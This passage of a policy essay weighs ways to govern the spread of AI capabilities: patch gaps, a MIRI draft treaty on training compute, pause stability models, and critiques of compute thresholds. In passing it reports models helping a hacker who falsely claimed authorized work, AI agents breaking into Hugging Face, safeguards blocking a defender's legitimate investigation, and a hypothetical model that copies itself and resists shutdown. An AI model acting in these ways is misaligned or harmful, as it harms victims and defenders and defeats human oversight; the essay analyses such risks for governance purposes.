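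Open-weight models were some months behind the leading models. Aspen Digital (2026) quotes the security company XBOW as saying that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, was not the next Mythos but would have been if released half a year earlier. UK AISI cautioned that the usual gap did not predict when open-weight models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Followers did not always need a new model either. Aspen Digital reports that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings by connecting older public Claude models to better tools and memory. Toner had worried in 2025 that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. When that happens, the buffer is shorter than one would expect from the gap between models.

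Less capable models can still do plenty of damage. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a not very skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using two commercial models from late 2025. The hacker claimed to be doing authorized security work, and the models rarely objected. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk.

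### When a fix reveals the flaw

After someone finds a flaw and writes a fix, the fix still has to reach users' machines. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, an interval security specialists call the patch gap. During that interval, anyone who studies the correction can work out what was wrong and attack users who still have the old version.

Turning a security fix into a working attack used to take scarce expertise. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had done this for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. In October, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported similar results with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. The model compromised six recent Firefox releases, working on its own from fixes that Mozilla had published but not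 yet shipped. An attack cost about $1,000 in compute.

This is a serious problem for the second view. An open model with at least this part of Mythos Preview's ability was released only four months after Mythos Preview was announced. Anthropic's public models could also do some of it with their safeguards switched off, so the true lead may have been shorter. The defensive work also gives attackers more to study. Epoch AI (2026) reports that major organizations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

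The buffer therefore has to be long enough for delivery as well as repair, and delivery is slow. Aspen Digital notes that the median time to fully resolve flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. In January 2027, Anthropic plans to move to a 30-day disclosure period for the more serious flaws it finds. This may push maintainers to work faster, though it won't add to their staff.

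Fixing software is still worthwhile despite the patch gap, because attackers with good models can find the flaws themselves. The gap also strengthens the case for measures that work even when a patch is late, such as the safer default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs that Anthropic recommends. Software makers can also shorten the gap by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them.

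Restricting the best models also hurts defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company tried to use commercial frontier models in its investigation, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Aspen Digital, Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Aspen Digital would rather the government help defenders get capable models, along with the training and staff to check the models' output.

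### Why biology is harder

A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of machines almost for free, while a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, and people have to agree to take it. Software defenders can also search their own code for weaknesses and remove them before an attack, which nobody can do with the human body.

Better AI may not be enough to defend against the misuse of weaker models. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Heim and Pilz say that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker for this reason. Watching the leading developers also gives a less dependable early warning here, since small developers can afford to train some biological tools.

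The ability to coach a novice through making a known pathogen is a fixed capability, so this danger can also spread. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer of time to prepare had already begun, because developers' own tests showed their models getting close to that capability.

Defenders have an advantage in biology because an attacker needs physical materials and a laboratory as well as instructions, which creates more places to stop the attempt. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can control some laboratory equipment. Toner would add stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Masks work equally well whichever AI model the attacker used, and governments can buy them before they know which pathogen to expect.

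These are large public programs, though, and hard to finish within a buffer of a year or two. Where attackers keep the advantage, Pilz and colleagues accept that governments may have to limit the spread of the capability. Heim and Pilz want the means to do so ready in advance, including tighter control over access to compute.

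## Third view: control chips and training to slow the spread

Defenses against some biological threats may not be ready in time, so supporters of the third view would lengthen the lag. The follower with $10 million from the earlier example waits 3.1 years to repeat a $1 billion training run. If limits on research cut software progress from 3x a year to 1.5x, it would wait 5.7 years. If chips and algorithms stopped improving, it could never afford the run.

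In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues for acting early. He begins by noting that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, while the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. Inspectors can find a site with 100,000 GPUs far more easily than they can watch every small cluster in the world.

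A finished model is also easy to copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier in the run. A developer who deleted them all would have no way to prove it to a rival government. Barnett concludes that governments should control training, because controlling a dangerous model after it exists would mean monitoring even small clusters.

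### A draft agreement

The rules Barnett has in mind come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a full draft treaty by MIRI staff, including Barnett. The treaty would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely, which might take decades. MIRI's main worry is that humans will lose control of AI, but the same rules would also slow the spread of capabilities that people could misuse.

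| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors approve each run in advance and may monitor it |
| Training runs below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Ban above 10²³ FLOP |
| Clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in declared, monitored data centers |

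GPT-4 used about 20 times as much training compute as the ceiling allows, and Grok 4 about 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models, and regulators could exempt work such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

The limit on clusters makes the ceiling harder to evade. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic efficiency, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so using unmonitored chips to exceed the main ceiling would be impractical. But the ceiling on further training is ten times lower, and they would reach it in about ten weeks. This is a serious weakness now that anyone can download a capable open-weight model and train it further.

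New chips should be fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data center.

Finding the chips already sold would be harder. Countries would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into monitored sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about a site with 1,000 and expect real difficulty with fewer than 100. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) likewise argues that as violations require less compute, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become intractable.

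### Why the ceiling has to fall

Suppose governments ban training runs above C₀ operations because that is how much compute a certain dangerous capability takes. Software progress then cuts the requirement by a factor *a* each year. To keep blocking the same capability, the ceiling has to fall at the same rate:

ceiling after t years = C₀ / aᵗ

If the ceiling starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and software progress is 3x a year, the ceiling must drop to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year. The table shows the ceilings for later years and how long the largest cluster the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored would take to reach each one. The last two columns use Epoch AI's broader estimate of 10x a year.

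| Years since the ban | Ceiling at 3x a year | Time for 16 H100s to reach it | Ceiling at 10x a year | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 20 years | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 years | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years | 10²³ | 10 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months | 10²² | 1 week |

Lowering the treaty's limit on training compute isn't enough, because by the third year, even at the slower rate, someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could train the banned model in nine months. The limit on cluster size has to come down too. If it fell 3x a year from 16 H100s, it would be below a single H100 within three years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to matter. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

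Someone also has to decide when to lower the ceiling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel lower it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. The MIRI draft gives a similar job to an international technical body, which would test models trained under the ceiling. Its director could change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree.

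This system would make evaluators' work easier, because the frontier would stop moving and they could focus on how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute. But they would discover an improvement only after someone had made it. The ceiling therefore needs a safety margin, and choosing one is hard for the same reasons that led Anthropic to drop its 6x figure.

### Limits on research

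The ceiling could stay where it is if software progress stopped. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also ban work on more efficient AI chips and on ways to spread a large training run across many small sites.

They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they would do it anyway, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A jump like that could make the ceiling far too high before anyone could revise it.

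Checking that nobody is doing banned research is harder than counting chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and offer asylum to whistleblowers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. A few people with ordinary computers could still work unnoticed, and interviews would achieve little if AI systems did the research.

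The research limits also face a legal problem. Since 1946, US law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether that is constitutional, and AI research is far more widespread than nuclear weapons research. The research limits look like the weakest part of the plan, and without them the ceiling lasts only a few years.

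### Changes nobody could undo

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five are advances in knowledge. One is steady progress in algorithms, and the other is new approaches that need much less training compute or get more out of a model by running it for longer. Once researchers know how to train a dangerous model on a few chips, a treaty cannot undo that knowledge.

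The other three concern models themselves. If a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model, nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted. If the developer releases it, people can run it on clusters too small to monitor. The third case is a released model that can copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a report by the research organization RAND that considered stopping such a model by using electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and notes that even these measures might fail.

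Barnett thinks governments could still reverse some of the political obstacles, such as a refusal to accept inspections. The spread of chips is harder to reverse. Governments should worry most about what researchers discover and which models developers train, because changing policy later won't undo either.

"Catastrophically dangerous" is a broad category here that includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. Barnett accepts that nobody can say in advance when a model will cross that line, and concludes that governments should act early. That is sensible if acting early has few downsides, but it gives governments no way to judge how early they need to act.

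Limits on training come too late for some dangerous abilities. The MIRI draft allows people to keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem dangerous enough to need control. Since then, Z.ai has released GLM 5.3, which can turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. A training ceiling can't remove that ability, so governments have only the second view's defenses against this kind of hacking.

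### How long a pause can hold

Even if two rivals agree to stop, the agreement gets harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, both countries' compute doubles every six months, and the follower gets 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader's methods. If the leader stops alone, the follower has less and less to copy and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

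If both countries pause training, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep installing chips. A follower that secretly restarts after a year has more compute and needs only 8.6 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. After two years, it needs 5.7 months. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret program would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. An agreement therefore has to verify how much compute each side is accumulating and require faster detection over time.

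Gan then asks whether cheating pays. In the model's units, a country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from an open race, and 3.2 from a secret restart that succeeds. If the other side discovers the restart in time, both end up racing. With *q* as the chance of escaping detection, cheating doesn't pay as long as

3.2q + 1.0(1 − q) ≤ 2.5

which means that *q* can be at most 68%. Inspectors need to catch only about a third of secret programs in time to remove the incentive, although a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

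Catching even a third costs more as the time to respond shrinks. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so it won't pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring cost for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, and from then on both countries would rather race than accept it. Halving the monitoring cost would mean the pause could last until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting. If both sides also promised to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors checked this, the pause would last until month 25.5. Closer rivals have less time, and a follower six months behind with as much compute as the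 leader could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

The 18.9-month figure depends on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. In a version with a much higher risk of catastrophe from racing, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. But the shrinking response time doesn't depend on the payoffs, and it is a problem for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which includes a five-year pause.

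Limiting chip production would help because the catch-up time would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing whatever the countries agree to, but the MIRI draft would let the United States and China cap yearly production at roughly what they need to replace old chips.

### Lost benefits, concentrated power and refusal

People would lose a great deal from a long halt, even if they kept the models they already have. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) estimates what users would lose if developers slowed down to do more safety research. Under one policy, they lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The smallest loss under any of the policies is 4.1%, if safety research is as productive as the model assumes. Those policies delay progress by a year at most. People would lose far more from a halt lasting decades, including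 any medicines that better models would have helped to find.

Scher and colleagues accept the restriction's drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower, or who worries mainly about misuse, could reasonably prefer a shorter or narrower restriction.

The plan also gives governments a lot of power. Officials would approve training runs and track where researchers work, and the United States and China alone would initially control the agreement's governing council. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and perhaps one to ten people would be in charge. They suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting to prevent abuse. Their reply is persuasive only to readers who already expect superintelligence soon. It also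 does little for other countries, which could propose changes to the agreement but not vote on them.

An agreement would also have to deal with states that refuse inspection. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause that others ignored might last a couple of years. Their draft would deny AI chips to countries that stay out and, as a last resort, allow military strikes on their data centers. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections under the START treaties despite deep distrust. Satellite images and records of chip sales could help monitor some of the sites inspectors can't visit. However, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea from leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and building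 weapons.

For now, neither the United States nor China seems ready to agree to a pause. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports.

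### What it would cost to get ready

Barnett answers that governments can prepare now and decide later. They could record where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location. They could also encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries. Barnett says these steps would cost relatively little today, and they would also help a government that only wanted to slow or steer AI development.

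That seems right for keeping records, but the more advanced tools are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control chips and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Meters built into chips to count operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Software can already recognize AI training with 95% accuracy when data centers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

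These delays strengthen the case for starting early. Because of them, a government wanting a verified pause next year would have to station inspectors in data centers, or switch the chips off and let its rivals check that they stayed off. Switching them off would end the use of existing models, and the MIRI draft is meant to protect that use.

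## Fourth view: training compute is a poor guide to danger

A ceiling on training compute works only if models below it can't do much harm, and a test schedule based on compute works only if danger grows roughly in step with compute. Some critics think the link between compute and capability is too unstable to support either policy. Others would watch the companies that build models, or what people do with them, rather than the models themselves.

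### Why size can mislead

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no government had given a scientific reason for setting its threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Small models were also overtaking much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the average score of the best small models rose from 39% to 77% in two years.

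These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, so a small model trained on far more text may have used as much compute as a large one.

Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. A regulator needs to know when a particular dangerous skill will appear, which forecasts of loss don't show. Programming ability has improved fairly predictably as compute grew by ten orders of magnitude, but other skills have improved much more erratically, and researchers often fit the trend curves to fewer than 100 models. Operation counts also don't reflect safety work, so two models trained with the same compute fall under the same rule even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

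Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a moving one. Evaluators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific risks that worry governments, and closely examine the top 5% to 10%. This would give new government institutes a predictable number of models to learn on. However, evaluators would have to test many models to decide which ones to examine closely. A percentile would also select the same share of models regardless of how many were dangerous.

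### How a model gains ability below a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists ways to get a more capable model without crossing a training compute threshold. For example, a developer can build a large model around a smaller one it has already trained, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute. The developer can also use distillation, further training or longer reasoning, and can combine these methods.

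Distillation can cut the compute needed for training to as little as a tenth, because the smaller model learns from a stronger model's answers as well as raw text. The American and European rules that Pistillo and Villalobos examined did not address this. A company could train a model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a smaller model distilled from it.

Further training barely changes general ability unless the developer does a lot of it. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate that reducing loss by 2% takes about 14% more compute. But a narrow skill such as math can improve a great deal with less than 10% more compute, and dangerous skills may be narrow too.

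Longer reasoning leaves the trained model unchanged. The model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. Both take more computing for each answer, so researchers call this *inference scaling* (inference means running a trained model). Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how much it helps. If a developer trained a model with C operations and then allows k times the usual computing per answer, the model performs about as well as one trained with

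C × k^0.7

operations.

Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a developer uses only 10²⁴.

| Step | Operations spent on training | Operations needed to match it by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a stronger model's outputs, for a 10x saving | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Train further, with another 15% | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 1.15 × 10²⁵ |
| Allow 100 times more computing per answer | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |

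The developer has used about 12% of the compute the threshold allows, but the result performs like a model trained with 29 times the threshold.

That is close to a best case, because it takes the full tenfold saving from distillation and assumes that the gains multiply, when some of them probably overlap. The benefit of extra inference also levels off. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that on most tasks it can replace about 100x of training compute before this happens. It can replace 1,000x to 10,000x on math and on programming, which is the skill closest to hacking, but only with 100,000 to a million times more inference.

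The cost depends on how many answers someone needs. A company with millions of customers would pay for the extra computing on every request. Ord thinks inference scaling could make open-weight and stolen models less dangerous, since whoever runs them has to pay for it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. If extra inference narrows the gap between open-weight and closed models, malicious actors can use the open ones without having to get around a company's safeguards. This second effect seems bigger for hacking, because an attacker may need only one working exploit, and GLM 5.3 produced attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each.

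Evaluators therefore can't treat a test score as a fixed property of a model. They have to let the model use as much compute per answer as a determined attacker could afford, and publish how much they allowed.

Developers can also use extra inference to train a better model. They let a model reason at length, train a new version to give the same answers straight away, and repeat. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way until it could play at about the level of a human professional without looking ahead. Ord is unsure whether the method would work for language models. If it did, a company's best internal model could improve quickly without anyone outside knowing, so Ord wants developers to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans.

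Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the thresholds rather than drop them. They would count further training once it passes 15% of the original compute, lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, and convert extra inference into equivalent training compute. The conversion is the hardest part to apply, because a regulator registering a model can't know in advance how much compute each user will run it with.

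### Progress without much more training compute

Epoch AI observed in its newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often machine-generated data aimed at the skills they want. This can greatly reduce the training compute needed. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

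Newer figures don't show whether compute growth paused. The 5x yearly growth on Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard is an average since 2020, and five years at 6x followed by one at 2x would also average 5x.

Over longer periods, compute looks like a better guide. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, report that compute and METR's time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They also assume that spending on compute helps produce better algorithms, so a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. But any two steadily growing quantities will track each other, whatever is driving them, and a six-year trend doesn't help much with surprises that arrive within a year.

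Compute used to give regulators some warning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that when scale was the main source of progress, regulators could see who was scaling up by tracking chips and energy. Progress from better data and longer reasoning is harder to see from outside.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would aim the rules at large developers. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI last year or plans to this year.

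They were partly responding to o1, the model OpenAI used to introduce long reasoning in September 2024. Even the smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at programming, and it almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many people had expected the next big advance to come from a much larger training run.

Training compute is also getting harder to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to count compute used to generate training data with another model, compute used in a run that crashed and had to restart, and compute used by a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could answer these questions, but that the answers would be intricate and would soon go out of date.

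They compare AI developers to banks. American regulators supervise many financial firms as organizations because a failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory. Some AI risks also don't come from a particular model. For example, a company might fail to protect a powerful algorithm from spies.

Under such a regime, evaluators would examine the company regularly. The company would report at set intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had looked for them. It would also report risky decisions made in between. Nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model. Anthropic's Risk Reports already work somewhat like this, but they follow Anthropic's own policy, which it can change. Ball and Ramakrishnan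 leave open how strict the law should be, and mention independent auditors as one possibility. According to Lawfare, US officials have considered a related design in which a self-regulatory organization would write binding rules for all frontier developers.

The rule would miss anyone who spends less than $1 billion, including the example follower with $10 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to developers far behind the frontier. They would still supervise the largest developers, where new kinds of risk are likely to appear first, and invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

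### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attach much less importance to the frontier. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that people can keep under control. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects its transformative effects to unfold over decades.

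On this view, harm depends on how people deploy a model. A model that finds software flaws is far more dangerous to a hospital that takes months to install updates than to a company that installs them overnight, though its training compute is the same in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to prioritize resilience.

This overlaps with the second view's case for adaptation but relies less on watching the leading developers. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defenses across society. Kapoor also objects, in Downes's summary, that extraordinary controls restrict people who aren't directly responsible for any harm. Resilience is difficult mainly because it requires many more people and organizations to act. The institute blames slow government for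 the lack of investment so far, and says intervening in AI companies is easier to justify than intervening in society at large.

Evaluators' priority would be finding out what actually goes wrong. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay (2025) lists research on downstream risks, better risk monitoring, and evidence gathering as a goal in its own right. Evaluators might spend less time on model scores and more on measuring how often AI-assisted attacks succeed and how quickly victims recover.

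That would be useful work, and too little of it happens now. But evidence from real incidents comes after somebody has been hurt, which is too late for a pandemic. Slow adoption is also less reassuring about misuse than about the economy, because a hacker can start using a new model the day it comes out. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving people, would arise during training, and users would be unlikely to notice them.

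### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept much of the criticism. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but every link is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it only to decide which developers to examine. Developers whose models exceeded the threshold would have to test them, and the results would determine which safeguards they needed. A developer whose model proved harmless could drop any precautions it had taken.

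Other laws work this way. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their systemic risks, without assuming that every platform of that size does harm.

Training compute suits a first filter, which has to be cheap and available early; capability tests and user counts come too late. A cloud provider can also check compute without seeing the model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, adds that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Outside checks on compute are still mostly theoretical, however. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

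Hooker objects that compute doesn't measure risk. A common reply is to use training-compute thresholds for screening. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement that the thresholds are useful for this purpose but need to be paired with rules on inference.

One of Heim and Koessler's forecasts now looks wrong. They recommended counting only the main training run and suggested lowering the threshold by about a factor of ten to allow for later improvements, which they thought were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. But o1, released later, improves its answers by using more inference compute, and a tenfold buffer is far too small if extra inference can replace 1,000x or more of training compute in programming. They were right that some of these techniques work better on larger models, which helps the biggest developers stay ahead, but a model below the threshold can become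 dangerous without overtaking theirs.

### What the filter misses

If a compute threshold is too high, a dangerous model may not be examined at all. Setting it low to be safe soon makes developers and evaluators waste time on many harmless models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds above 10²³ at the end of 2024.

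People who modify existing models add to the problem. By then the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 variants of Meta's Llama models alone. Heim and Koessler think testing every variant would be impractical, so they would have evaluators apply further training and other improvements to the original model to find out what others could get from it. That is sensible, but it helps only with models the filter has already caught.

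Small models with a dangerous specialty are the hardest case for compute thresholds. AI tools for biology generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models, and their abilities depend more on the quality of their data. A 2023 US order, since revoked, set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Hooker points out that one model soon exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without seeming clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. A $1 billion spending rule wouldn't cover a university laboratory.

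Hooker's suggestion of grouping models by purpose looks like a better start. Regulators could ask developers whether they plan to train on data about dangerous pathogens, and require tests of any model trained on such data, however small. Developers would know the answer before training began, as an early filter requires. But regulators would have to inspect the training data to check the answer, and companies guard that data closely. The rule would also miss a general-purpose model that learned the same skill from ordinary scientific papers.

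## How fast does a given capability get cheaper to train?

The lag depends heavily on the rate of software progress, and researchers' central estimates of that rate range from about 1.6x to about 60x a year. With chips improving 1.49x a year, the follower with $10 million would wait more than five years to repeat a $1 billion training run at the low estimate, but about one year at the high one.

### Two ways to estimate software progress

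The simpler method is to fit lines. A researcher picks a capability level, such as a certain test score, and finds the first model that reached it. The researcher then finds each later model that reached it with less compute than any before, plots the models' compute against their release dates, and draws a line through the points. If the first model took 10²⁵ operations and the model that matched it with the least compute a year later took 10²⁴, software progress was 10x over that year. The result is close to what a follower wants to know, and the method requires no theory of how compute produces capability. But each line usually passes through only a handful of models, so one unusual model can change its slope.

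The other way is to fit a statistical model of compute, capability and time to many AI models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined results from 38 tests to put 179 AI models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of

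exp(Δb / k)

The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share their software and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Together, these figures imply that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family alone gives an estimate of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20x. Each family contains only four models, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the results differed so much.

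### What the estimates say

For some time the standard estimate was 3x a year, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining, the main run in which a model learns to predict text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives roughly 2x to 6x a year.

Aaron Scher got much higher numbers by fitting lines to models from 2023 to 2025. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the median line gives 16x a year and a weighted mean gives about 60x. The median is safer because one line implies 30,000x a year, which pulls up the mean. Scher's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

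Scher measured how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Software progress may advance the frontier more slowly than this, because developers who are catching up can train on the leading model's outputs and already know that the goal is reachable. The catch-up rate is still the right one to use for estimating the lag.

The figure of 10x a year from Epoch AI's newsletter is Ho's own best guess, made in 2026 after reviewing the evidence. Ho said it might change from day to day.

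| Method | Software progress per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, 2012–2023, pretraining only (2024) | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Statistical model using Llama families (2025) | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Lines fitted to the same data (2025) | 10x (median) | 2x to 400x |
| Regression on compute and release date (2025) | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Scher's lines, 2023–2025 (2025) | 16x (median), 60x (weighted mean) | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x |
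| Ho's overall judgement (2026) | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The ranges are only loosely comparable. Some are 95% intervals, some are 80% intervals, and one is simply the spread between lines.

### Why they differ so much

This rate is hard to measure, partly because researchers don't know the training compute of many leading models and have to guess it or leave those models out. Tests also saturate too quickly for researchers to track one capability for long. A developer can train a model to do well on a popular test without improving it much elsewhere, which makes software progress look faster than it is.

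Distilled models complicate the count further. Researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger model whose outputs it learned from. That is reasonable for a follower with access to those outputs, but it understates the compute needed to start from nothing. Ho and colleagues got 6x when they tried to exclude distilled models and 5x when they included them. The exclusion was probably incomplete, because developers often don't say whether a model is distilled.

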